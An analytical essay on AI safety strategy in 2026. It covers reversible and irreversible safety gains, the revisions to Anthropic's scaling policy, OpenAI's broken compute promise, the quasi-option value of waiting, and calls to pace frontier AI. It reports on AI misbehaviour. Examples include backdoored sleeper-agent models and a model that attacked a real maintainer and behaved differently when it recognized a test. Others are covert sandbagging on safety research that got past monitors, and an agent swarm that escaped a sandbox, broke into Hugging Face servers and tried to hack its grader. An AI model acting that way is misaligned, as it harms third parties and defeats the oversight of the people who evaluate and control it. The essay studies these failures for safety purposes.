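The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expected them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Engineers also get only one launch for a space probe, and testing it on the ground still makes it much more likely to work.

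Researchers can deliberately create some dangerous failures in models too weak to do harm. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and one method taught the models to hide it better. This is useful to know before anyone depends on such training. But the researchers planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how likely a model is to develop it on its own.

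OpenAI relies on a similar idea in what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use and misuse them. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it used to see the arrival of AGI as a single moment, which called for extreme caution with the models leading up to it. It now expects a continuous series of systems and believes the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If progress turns out to be discontinuous, much of this reasoning fails, because the current system will not be a good guide to the next.

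History offers some support for learning from experience. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. They examined toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, mentions trial and error among the strategies they identified. Morone and Woodhouse recognized that the record may partly reflect luck, and the review cites Bhopal and Chernobyl as catastrophes outside the United States.

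Genetic engineering is the most encouraging of these cases. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference the next year, they agreed on precautions based on how dangerous each experiment might be, and the US government later relaxed its rules gradually as the evidence became more reassuring. The biologists learned in small steps, but they started with strict precautions and loosened them. An AI company can do the same by giving a new model to a few users under close supervision and widening access as results come in. This is much safer than releasing it widely and adding safeguards after each accident.

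The biologists could study how microbes survive and spread, and they had a fairly clear idea of what they feared. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new. AI researchers lack that advantage because they can't yet reliably explain why a model does what it does. The article also describes a tension between knowing enough about a risk and still being able to control it. Iterative deployment involves this tension, since the company learns something from every release, but each release also makes more people dependent on the model.

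Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the last step is different, but they disagree about how much of what people learn earlier will carry over to it. That depends on how large the step is. If each model is only slightly more capable than one that people have studied thoroughly, the lessons have a good chance of holding. They are much less likely to hold after a big jump. Earlier work could still help show which methods fail, but people would have weak grounds for trusting the methods that had passed earlier tests.

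A gradual approach may also give less warning than hoped. A fairly weak AI might attempt something drastic, fail, and alarm people while there was still time to respond. But an AI that expected to fail would have a reason to behave well until its chances improved.

### When models recognize a test

All these arguments for learning assume that people can see how models really behave. Two studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt this.

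The first followed an incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the test did not reflect normal customer use.

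*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A safety team that only asked models such questions would have got the wrong impression of how this one behaved.

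Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test and attacks half the time when it doesn't. An older model that recognizes 20% of tests would attack in 40% of all tests, while a newer one that recognizes 70% would attack in only 15%. The test results would show a large improvement, even though both models would attack equally often in real use.

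The newer models may well have improved for better reasons than suspecting a test. A model can also suspect a test and behave as it would anyway. Staff could separately examine the runs where the model doesn't mention a test, but it may still suspect one. More realistic tests would help, although the July incident showed that a test with access to the real world can do real damage.

### When monitors miss bad work

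The second study is about using models to do safety research, which many people hope will let safety work keep up with faster progress. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the tasks were research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when told they were safety research.

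The model seems to have had ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. A refusal would also have been much better feedback. Researchers who know a model has refused can find another way to do the work, but if it quietly does a poor job, they may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

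OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so tests on that model would not have revealed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. This is a modest version of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since a problem absent in one model appeared in a more capable one and got past the system meant to catch it.

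But staff did catch it. They noticed something odd and measured the effect with a fairly simple comparison, and the company published the result while the problem was still survivable. This is what Weick meant by a miniature experiment. A good small win for safety teams would be to keep running matched tasks like these on every new model instead of relying on monitors to notice bad work. In Epoch's experiment, too, having a human method for comparison let people see that the models had overstated their results.

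Such comparisons work best when people already know what good work looks like. They will be harder to make for problems that no human has solved, where models' help would matter most.

### Harm that arrives in small steps

AI could also cause irreversible harm without a sudden jump. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of changes, none alarming enough to make people stop it. This could happen without any AI seizing power or deceiving anyone.

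Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider people's interests. For example, a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies might listen to its citizens as little as some governments funded by oil do. The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers may use their wealth to lobby for laws that favor AI, which would further reduce people's influence.

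Feedback could be prompt and accurate and still give no warning, because each decision to hand work to AI looks like a success. A hospital that lets AI schedule its staff will probably see shorter waiting times, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules will finish them sooner. Anyone who refuses to hand over such work may lose out to a competitor or a rival country.

Lindblom's method could make this worse, because it compares each option with the current situation, which keeps changing. Suppose people hand over 2% of their remaining decisions to AI each year. No single year looks very different from the last, but after 34 years they make about half as many decisions as at the start. At 10% a year, they reach that point in less than seven years.

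People with capable and loyal AI systems could ask them for a warning and then vote or regulate accordingly, which might work if people acted early enough. But a warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure, and by the time most people are worried, they may have lost much of the influence they would need to change course.

Small wins suit gradual harm better than sudden catastrophe, because people get many chances to act. But they need to compare the present with a fixed starting point as well as with last year. Safety staff could start at their own company by recording how much of its research, testing and review people still do themselves, and by agreeing in advance on a minimum that the company can go below only if the board decides to.

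## Gains that can be reversed and losses that cannot

A board that sets a minimum for human involvement in research can lower it the next year, and AI companies have already taken back some of their safety commitments. Weick expected small wins to be more durable, writing that they "preserve gains" and "cannot unravel". Which gains last matters a great deal if the danger is irreversible.

### Counting a thousand sheets of paper

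Weick supports the claim with a fable from a 1982 book by Alfred Kuhn and Robert Beam. Someone has to count out 1,000 sheets of paper while other people keep interrupting, and each interruption makes the person lose count. If they count all the sheets in one sequence, they may have to recount as many as 999. If they make stacks of 100, they have to recount at most 108 items (nine finished stacks and 99 loose sheets). If they make stacks of ten and combine those into stacks of 100, they have to recount at most 27 items (nine large stacks, nine small ones and nine loose sheets).

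The stacks also make the person far more likely to finish. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each sheet. On average, someone who needs an unbroken run of 1,000 must count about 2.3 million sheets, while someone who makes stacks of 100 must count about 1,700.

Weick compares a large reform such as the Equal Rights Amendment to the single long count. It needs many people to act together, and if one crucial piece is missing, they have to start again. He compares a small win to a finished stack.

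But Kuhn and Beam assume that interruptions leave the finished stacks intact. One of Weick's examples of an interruption is a change of political administration, and a new administration may set out to undo what the last one did.

Even occasional reversals can limit how much small wins add up to. Suppose safety staff win four equal-sized improvements a year, and each one has a 10% chance of being lost in any later year. The total levels off at about 40, because by then they lose about as many each year as they win. If they need 100, they will probably never reach it.

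### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. It listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. One set of safeguards, called ASL-3, protects against misuse and theft. If a model needed ASL-3 before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic could try temporary measures that were just as reliable. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until its security was good enough. Anthropic promised to prepare by writing procedures for pausing training and running exercises.

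The exception Greenblatt noted, for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards, was in a footnote. If Anthropic used it, the company would also press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. The table compares the two versions.

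| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or delaying | Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that is not ready | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Preparing to pause | Written procedures and exercises | No mention |
| Security against theft by states | Required for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
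| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models with certain abilities | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Anthropic may still rehearse pauses, but it no longer promises to.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

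Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic and led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year, gives a further reason in *responsible scaling policy v3*. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years a model would need protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to provide this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Declaring that a model needed this protection would therefore have badly damaged the company, which put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that it didn't. Karnofsky didn't think their judgments had been unreasonable, but wanted to remove the pressure.

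This is a serious problem for any promise to stop, because the people who decide whether the condition is met may lose a lot by saying it is. Another way to deal with it is to let someone else decide. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but reviewers who only comment on a report can't order a pause.

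The timing is also somewhat suspicious. The old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced misalignment risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had long campaigned for the rewrite, which suggests that the company did not invent its reasons that month, but it still removed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

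GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny, and that a pause would have shown the company took the danger seriously. They became more positive because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that one of the best-known gains in AI safety was probably worth less than it seemed.

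### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The company later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work throughout OpenAI, not just one team.

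The words "secured so far" fixed the amount from the start, so it would not grow with the company's computing power. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. Staff who negotiate for resources at a fast-growing company should therefore ask for a share of each year's total and for regular figures on what they receive.

The promise was not a small win by Weick's definition, because nobody had implemented it. But it looked like one, and employees who celebrate an announcement may stop pressing for the promised computers.

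### Losing ground in small steps

Anthropic had weakened its promise before 2026. GovAI notes that the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define warning signs for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for withdrawing this promise without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changing the policy, which required board approval. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated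 insiders. The company argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

Each change had a reason, and most were too technical to provoke much of a fight. Weick counted this as an advantage of small wins, since opponents tolerate small defeats. This tolerance helps the other side just as much when safety staff lose.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes a similar drift in Anthropic's whole strategy. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to believe that pushing toward recursive self-improvement was desirable.

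Zarkesh thinks good intentions helped cause this. People who believe their company is more responsible than its competitors have a strong moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of those competitors, because otherwise their own speed would be harder to defend. Zarkesh admits underestimating this bias until after leaving.

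The letter is one former employee's interpretation, and the early stages came before Zarkesh joined. A company can also have good reasons to change strategy when the technology and its competitors change. But if the account is right, Anthropic's strategy drifted in much the way Kulveit and colleagues fear whole societies will. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic much credit for recent sacrifices, such as admitting outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next model.

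### The gains that lasted

Anthropic kept several safeguards when it rewrote its scaling policy. The most important are the ASL-3 protections, which include programs called classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to maintain or improve these protections.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this way without something like the old policy. Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Other teams had to fit them into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partners who offered the models elsewhere ran them too. Many people therefore had a part in keeping the system going.

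Anthropic also published a report on these safeguards. When staff later discussed weakening one of them, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report did not forbid anything, but it made the safeguards harder to reverse quietly, which shows how one modest win can protect another.

The classifiers already existed, and the company knew what they cost. The pause was only a promise about the future, and keeping it would have meant giving up more and more as competitors got closer and the models became more valuable. Both were in the same policy, so being written down doesn't explain why the classifiers lasted and the promise didn't. Weick's requirement that a small win be complete and implemented is useful here because it excludes most of what the companies took back.

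Unfortunately, it also excludes some measures people would need most in an emergency. A pause, for example, can't be completed before the emergency begins. A company is also most likely to drop an expensive safeguard when competition is fiercest, which may be when the safeguard matters most.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year for nine years and 10% in the tenth, when models are far more capable and a competitor is close behind. A safeguard halves the risk in each year a company uses it. The total risk over the ten years is 17.8% without the safeguard and 9.2% with it throughout. Using the safeguard for the first nine years and dropping it in the tenth lowers the total risk to 14.0%. Using it only in the tenth year lowers the total risk more, to 13.2%.

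Staff can make a gain harder to reverse by involving people whom the company doesn't control. A law is the clearest example because executives can't repeal it. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. A safeguard that a company adopts voluntarily may therefore last longest if lawmakers require it before the company drops it.

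### What waiting is worth

Because gains can be reversed and some losses cannot, a choice that only postpones a loss can be worth more than it appears. Two groups of economists worked this out in 1974 for problems other than AI.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but if it develops the land now, it can't get the wilderness back. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has the extra benefit of letting the government use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value.

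In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry similarly concludes that planners will choose irreversible projects too often if they replace each uncertain outcome with its average and ignore the chance to learn. Both arguments apply even to someone who has no fear of risk and wants only the best result on average.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A company has a new model that it can't recall after release. If the model is safe, releasing it is worth 100, and if it is unsafe, the result is −1,000. The company thinks there is an 8% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth

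0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12

This is positive, so a company that had to choose between releasing the model now and never releasing it should go ahead. But it could also wait. Suppose waiting cuts the benefit of a safe model to 90, because customers get it later. If the company learns nothing in the meantime and then releases the model anyway, waiting is worth

0.92 × 90 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 2.8

If the company instead finds out for certain whether the model is safe, it will release only a safe one, and waiting is worth

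0.92 × 90 = 82.8

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two figures, which is 80. It comes entirely from avoiding the release of an unsafe model. In this example, the company should wait even if the delay cuts the benefit of a safe model from 100 to 14.

Tests are never perfect, so suppose they catch only a fraction q of unsafe models and never reject a safe one. Waiting is then worth

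82.8 − 80 × (1 − q)

Waiting to test the model is better than releasing it at once if the tests catch more than about 11.5% of unsafe models. Because the possible loss is so large, even a fairly poor test is enough to justify waiting, though a test that the model always recognizes might not be.

In practice, people may wait a long time and learn little. Karnofsky describes a large gray zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of misuse was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a delay sets the company back every month without answering the question, executives will eventually end it. Staff who want a delay will have a better case if they can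 name a test that would probably answer the question and say how long it will take.

### If a rival may go first

A rival may release a similar model while the company waits. Suppose this would leave the waiting company with no benefit and the same expected loss of 80, because the rival's model is just as likely to be unsafe. If the chance of this is c, waiting with full learning is worth

(1 − c) × 82.8 − c × 80

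Waiting alone stops paying once c exceeds about 43%. This is a version of Anthropic's argument against promising to pause on its own.

Zarkesh's worry about bias matters a lot here. If staff think there is a 30% chance that the rival will go first, they should wait, because waiting is worth 34. At 50%, waiting is worth only 1.4 and they should release the model. People with an incentive to distrust their competitors could easily misjudge the chance by 20 percentage points.

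The calculation also assumes that the company prevents the rival's release by going first. If the rival is equally likely to release its model either way, the company faces the rival's risk whether or not it waits, so it has less to gain by hurrying. If we simply add the two risks, waiting is better until c reaches about 86%. AI companies usually answer a competitor's release with one of their own, so the higher figure seems more accurate for an ordinary product. The lower one may be right if the first company to build a very powerful system could stop others from building unsafe ones.

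An agreement can change the answer by making the rival less likely to go ahead. In the original version of the example, waiting is worth −15 if c is 60%, but 50 if an agreement reduces c to 20%. The employees who asked the US government in July 2026 for a way to pace AI wanted help with this part of the problem. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for rules to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such rules would resemble the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but would also apply to its competitors.

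### Wins that keep later choices open

In the example, the company gains from waiting only if it is willing to hold back an unsafe model. If it would release the model whatever the tests showed, waiting is worth 2.8, the same as if it had learned nothing. So a useful question about any small win is whether it lets people stop or delay later, or only improves a plan the company has already committed to.

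Anthropic's new waiting period is an example of the first kind. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This gives staff time to look for flaws, which might be much harder to trace and remove once the model has helped to shape its successors. Two weeks is a short delay, and it gives people a regular chance to object.

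The classifiers that block dangerous requests are an example of the second kind. They make a released model safer but don't make it easier for the company to decide against a release. They may even make a release more likely, since executives can cite them as a reason to go ahead.

Improvements to a plan that won't change can still be very valuable. In the example, if a safeguard cuts the chance that the model is unsafe from 8% to 6%, releasing the model at once is worth 34 instead of 12. But the safeguard would have to cut that chance to less than 1.6% to be worth as much as waiting and finding out for certain. If nobody at the company would ever stop a release, improvements like this are the only wins that help.

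The ability to stop is also worth little if people are unlikely to use it. Suppose the tests catch half of unsafe models, and executives act on half of the bad results. A quarter of unsafe releases are then stopped, and waiting is worth 22.8. If executives act on one bad result in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, and the company would do better to release the model immediately. A team with good tests and no influence may therefore reduce the risk more by winning the right to block a release than by improving the tests.

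Anthropic's recent history shows that a company can delay without having promised to. In April 2026 it added a line to its policy clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it put off training its next model. But executives decide whether to pause, and employees can't use the policy to overrule them. Pausing also takes preparation. Someone has to know which training runs and automated agents to halt, in what order, and how to check that they have stopped. The exercises that Anthropic promised in its old policy would have been a good small win, because they would have taken few resources and been useful whatever the company later decided about pausing.

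### When delay is irreversible too

Lost time can't be recovered either. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a medicine sooner, some patients will die before the medicine arrives. A careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over the industry for good. Amodei opposes a complete stop to AI development, partly because of its benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

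*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Suppose that waiting could also lead to a permanent loss of 500, for example because a reckless government gains control of the technology. If the chance of that loss is 10%, waiting with full learning is still worth 32.8, which is better than releasing the model now. At 15%, waiting is worth only 7.8, and the company should not wait. People who want to delay therefore have to compare the permanent losses that could follow from releasing with those that could follow from waiting, because irreversibility alone doesn't settle the question.

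They should also check whether a supposed cost is real. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is little evidence of what a longer delay would cost, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, but it is some evidence against the assumption that executives can never afford to wait.

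The benefit of the delay depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Those employees may well make the next model safer. But if Anthropic will start training in January whatever they find, the delay has no quasi-option value, and its benefit comes only from the improvements they finish by then.

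## Gradual pressure and sudden change at AI companies in 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. In November it delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. The delay was short, but it followed a summer and autumn in which AI companies publicly changed course several times. Small wins are supposed to bring gradual change. If companies change in bursts instead, the quiet work of their safety staff may have contributed to this burst or had little to do with it.

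### Three theories of abrupt change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology for *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that policies stay almost the same for long periods and then change a lot quickly. During the stable periods, a small group of officials and companies controls an issue, and most people accept the group's description of it. If that description loses credibility, other people take an interest and bring the issue to courts or committees where the old group has less power. Each success attracts more people, which leads to further change.

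One of their main cases is nuclear power in the United States. For two decades after the Second World War, a few officials and companies ran the industry, and the public mostly thought of it as a source of cheap, clean energy. Then doubts about safety spread, and opponents took their concerns to courts, state regulators and new committees in Congress. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. Most of the change came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the turning point.

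John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews about US health and transport policy. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. They sometimes come together, for example after a disaster or an election, and open a policy window, a short period when a previously unachievable change becomes possible. In 1970, Nixon administration officials wanted something to offer voters worried about medical costs. The physician Paul Ellwood already had a plan for prepaid health care, and the administration soon adopted it. If Ellwood had started work on the plan only that year, the officials might have chosen something else.

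In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. He argued that people hide their opinions when expressing them could get them into trouble, and that each will speak openly only after a certain number of others have. Suppose ten researchers all think their company is moving too fast. One will say so publicly whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have, and six more will speak once three, four, five, six, seven and eight others have, respectively. The tenth will never speak. Only the first researcher speaks, so the company appears to have just one unhappy researcher.

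Now suppose one of the two people who needed two others to speak first becomes willing to follow just one. That person becomes the second speaker, which is enough for the third to speak, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. Only one person became slightly bolder, and nobody changed their mind about the company. Because people keep their thresholds to themselves, no outsider could have predicted this.

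In all three theories, pressure can build for years without visible results. This offers safety staff only limited reassurance, because pressure that achieves nothing would look the same.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a call for pacing

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and obtain information for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in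 late August.

On July 28, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the pacing statement mentioned earlier. It had 1,134 signatories that day and 1,171 the next day. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

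*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the staff as asking for an option to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. The signatories included senior leaders such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In Kuran's terms, a public list of names shows each employee how many colleagues would be on their side. But employees risked little by signing a statement that their boss had signed too, so the list is weak evidence of how many would have defied their employer.

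On September 8 (September 7 in Fortune's account), Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

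Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that employees worried more the more senior they were. On September 10 Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted an estimate like Hubinger's.

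This looks a lot like Kuran's example. The worry already existed in 2022, when the typical machine learning researcher in a survey Nolan cites gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI with similarly terrible results. The change was that people with important jobs voiced the worry more openly. But not all of them had been hiding their views, and some may have become more worried after the July attack.

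On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable and just as misaligned. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

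Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but he argued that even one or two extra years of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

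### Promises, working arrangements and laws

The most substantial result so far is the access outside evaluators have gained. In Amodei's proposal, evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Evaluators who work inside a company might find out whether it ignored a warning three months before releasing a model, which they couldn't tell from seeing the model only just before release.

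Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar public commitment on September 12, but OpenAI was slower to carry it out. It was still finalizing contracts on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

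OpenAI's political position also shifted. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent auditing. Greg Brockman, its president, called off a further $25 million gift to a political group that promotes the AI industry's interests. Some researchers had publicly criticized the group. These were real changes in behavior, but neither made a model safer by itself. A company can endorse a bill and still lobby to weaken it, and Brockman could still donate next year.

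In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety pledge at the White House. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace the frontier as a whole. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued.

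Anthropic began to follow parts of this outline voluntarily, with the training delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones. But the law that Amodei, its chief executive, proposes would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), more than four times as long.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits and need adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

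Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, but a model might become much more dangerous through better planning or tool use while its perplexity hardly changed. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made a similar objection on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and argued that companies could easily game the measure. But he also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

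The table shows how far each change had got by early December, and who could undo it.

| Change | Stage reached | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Working | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four organizations | OpenAI |
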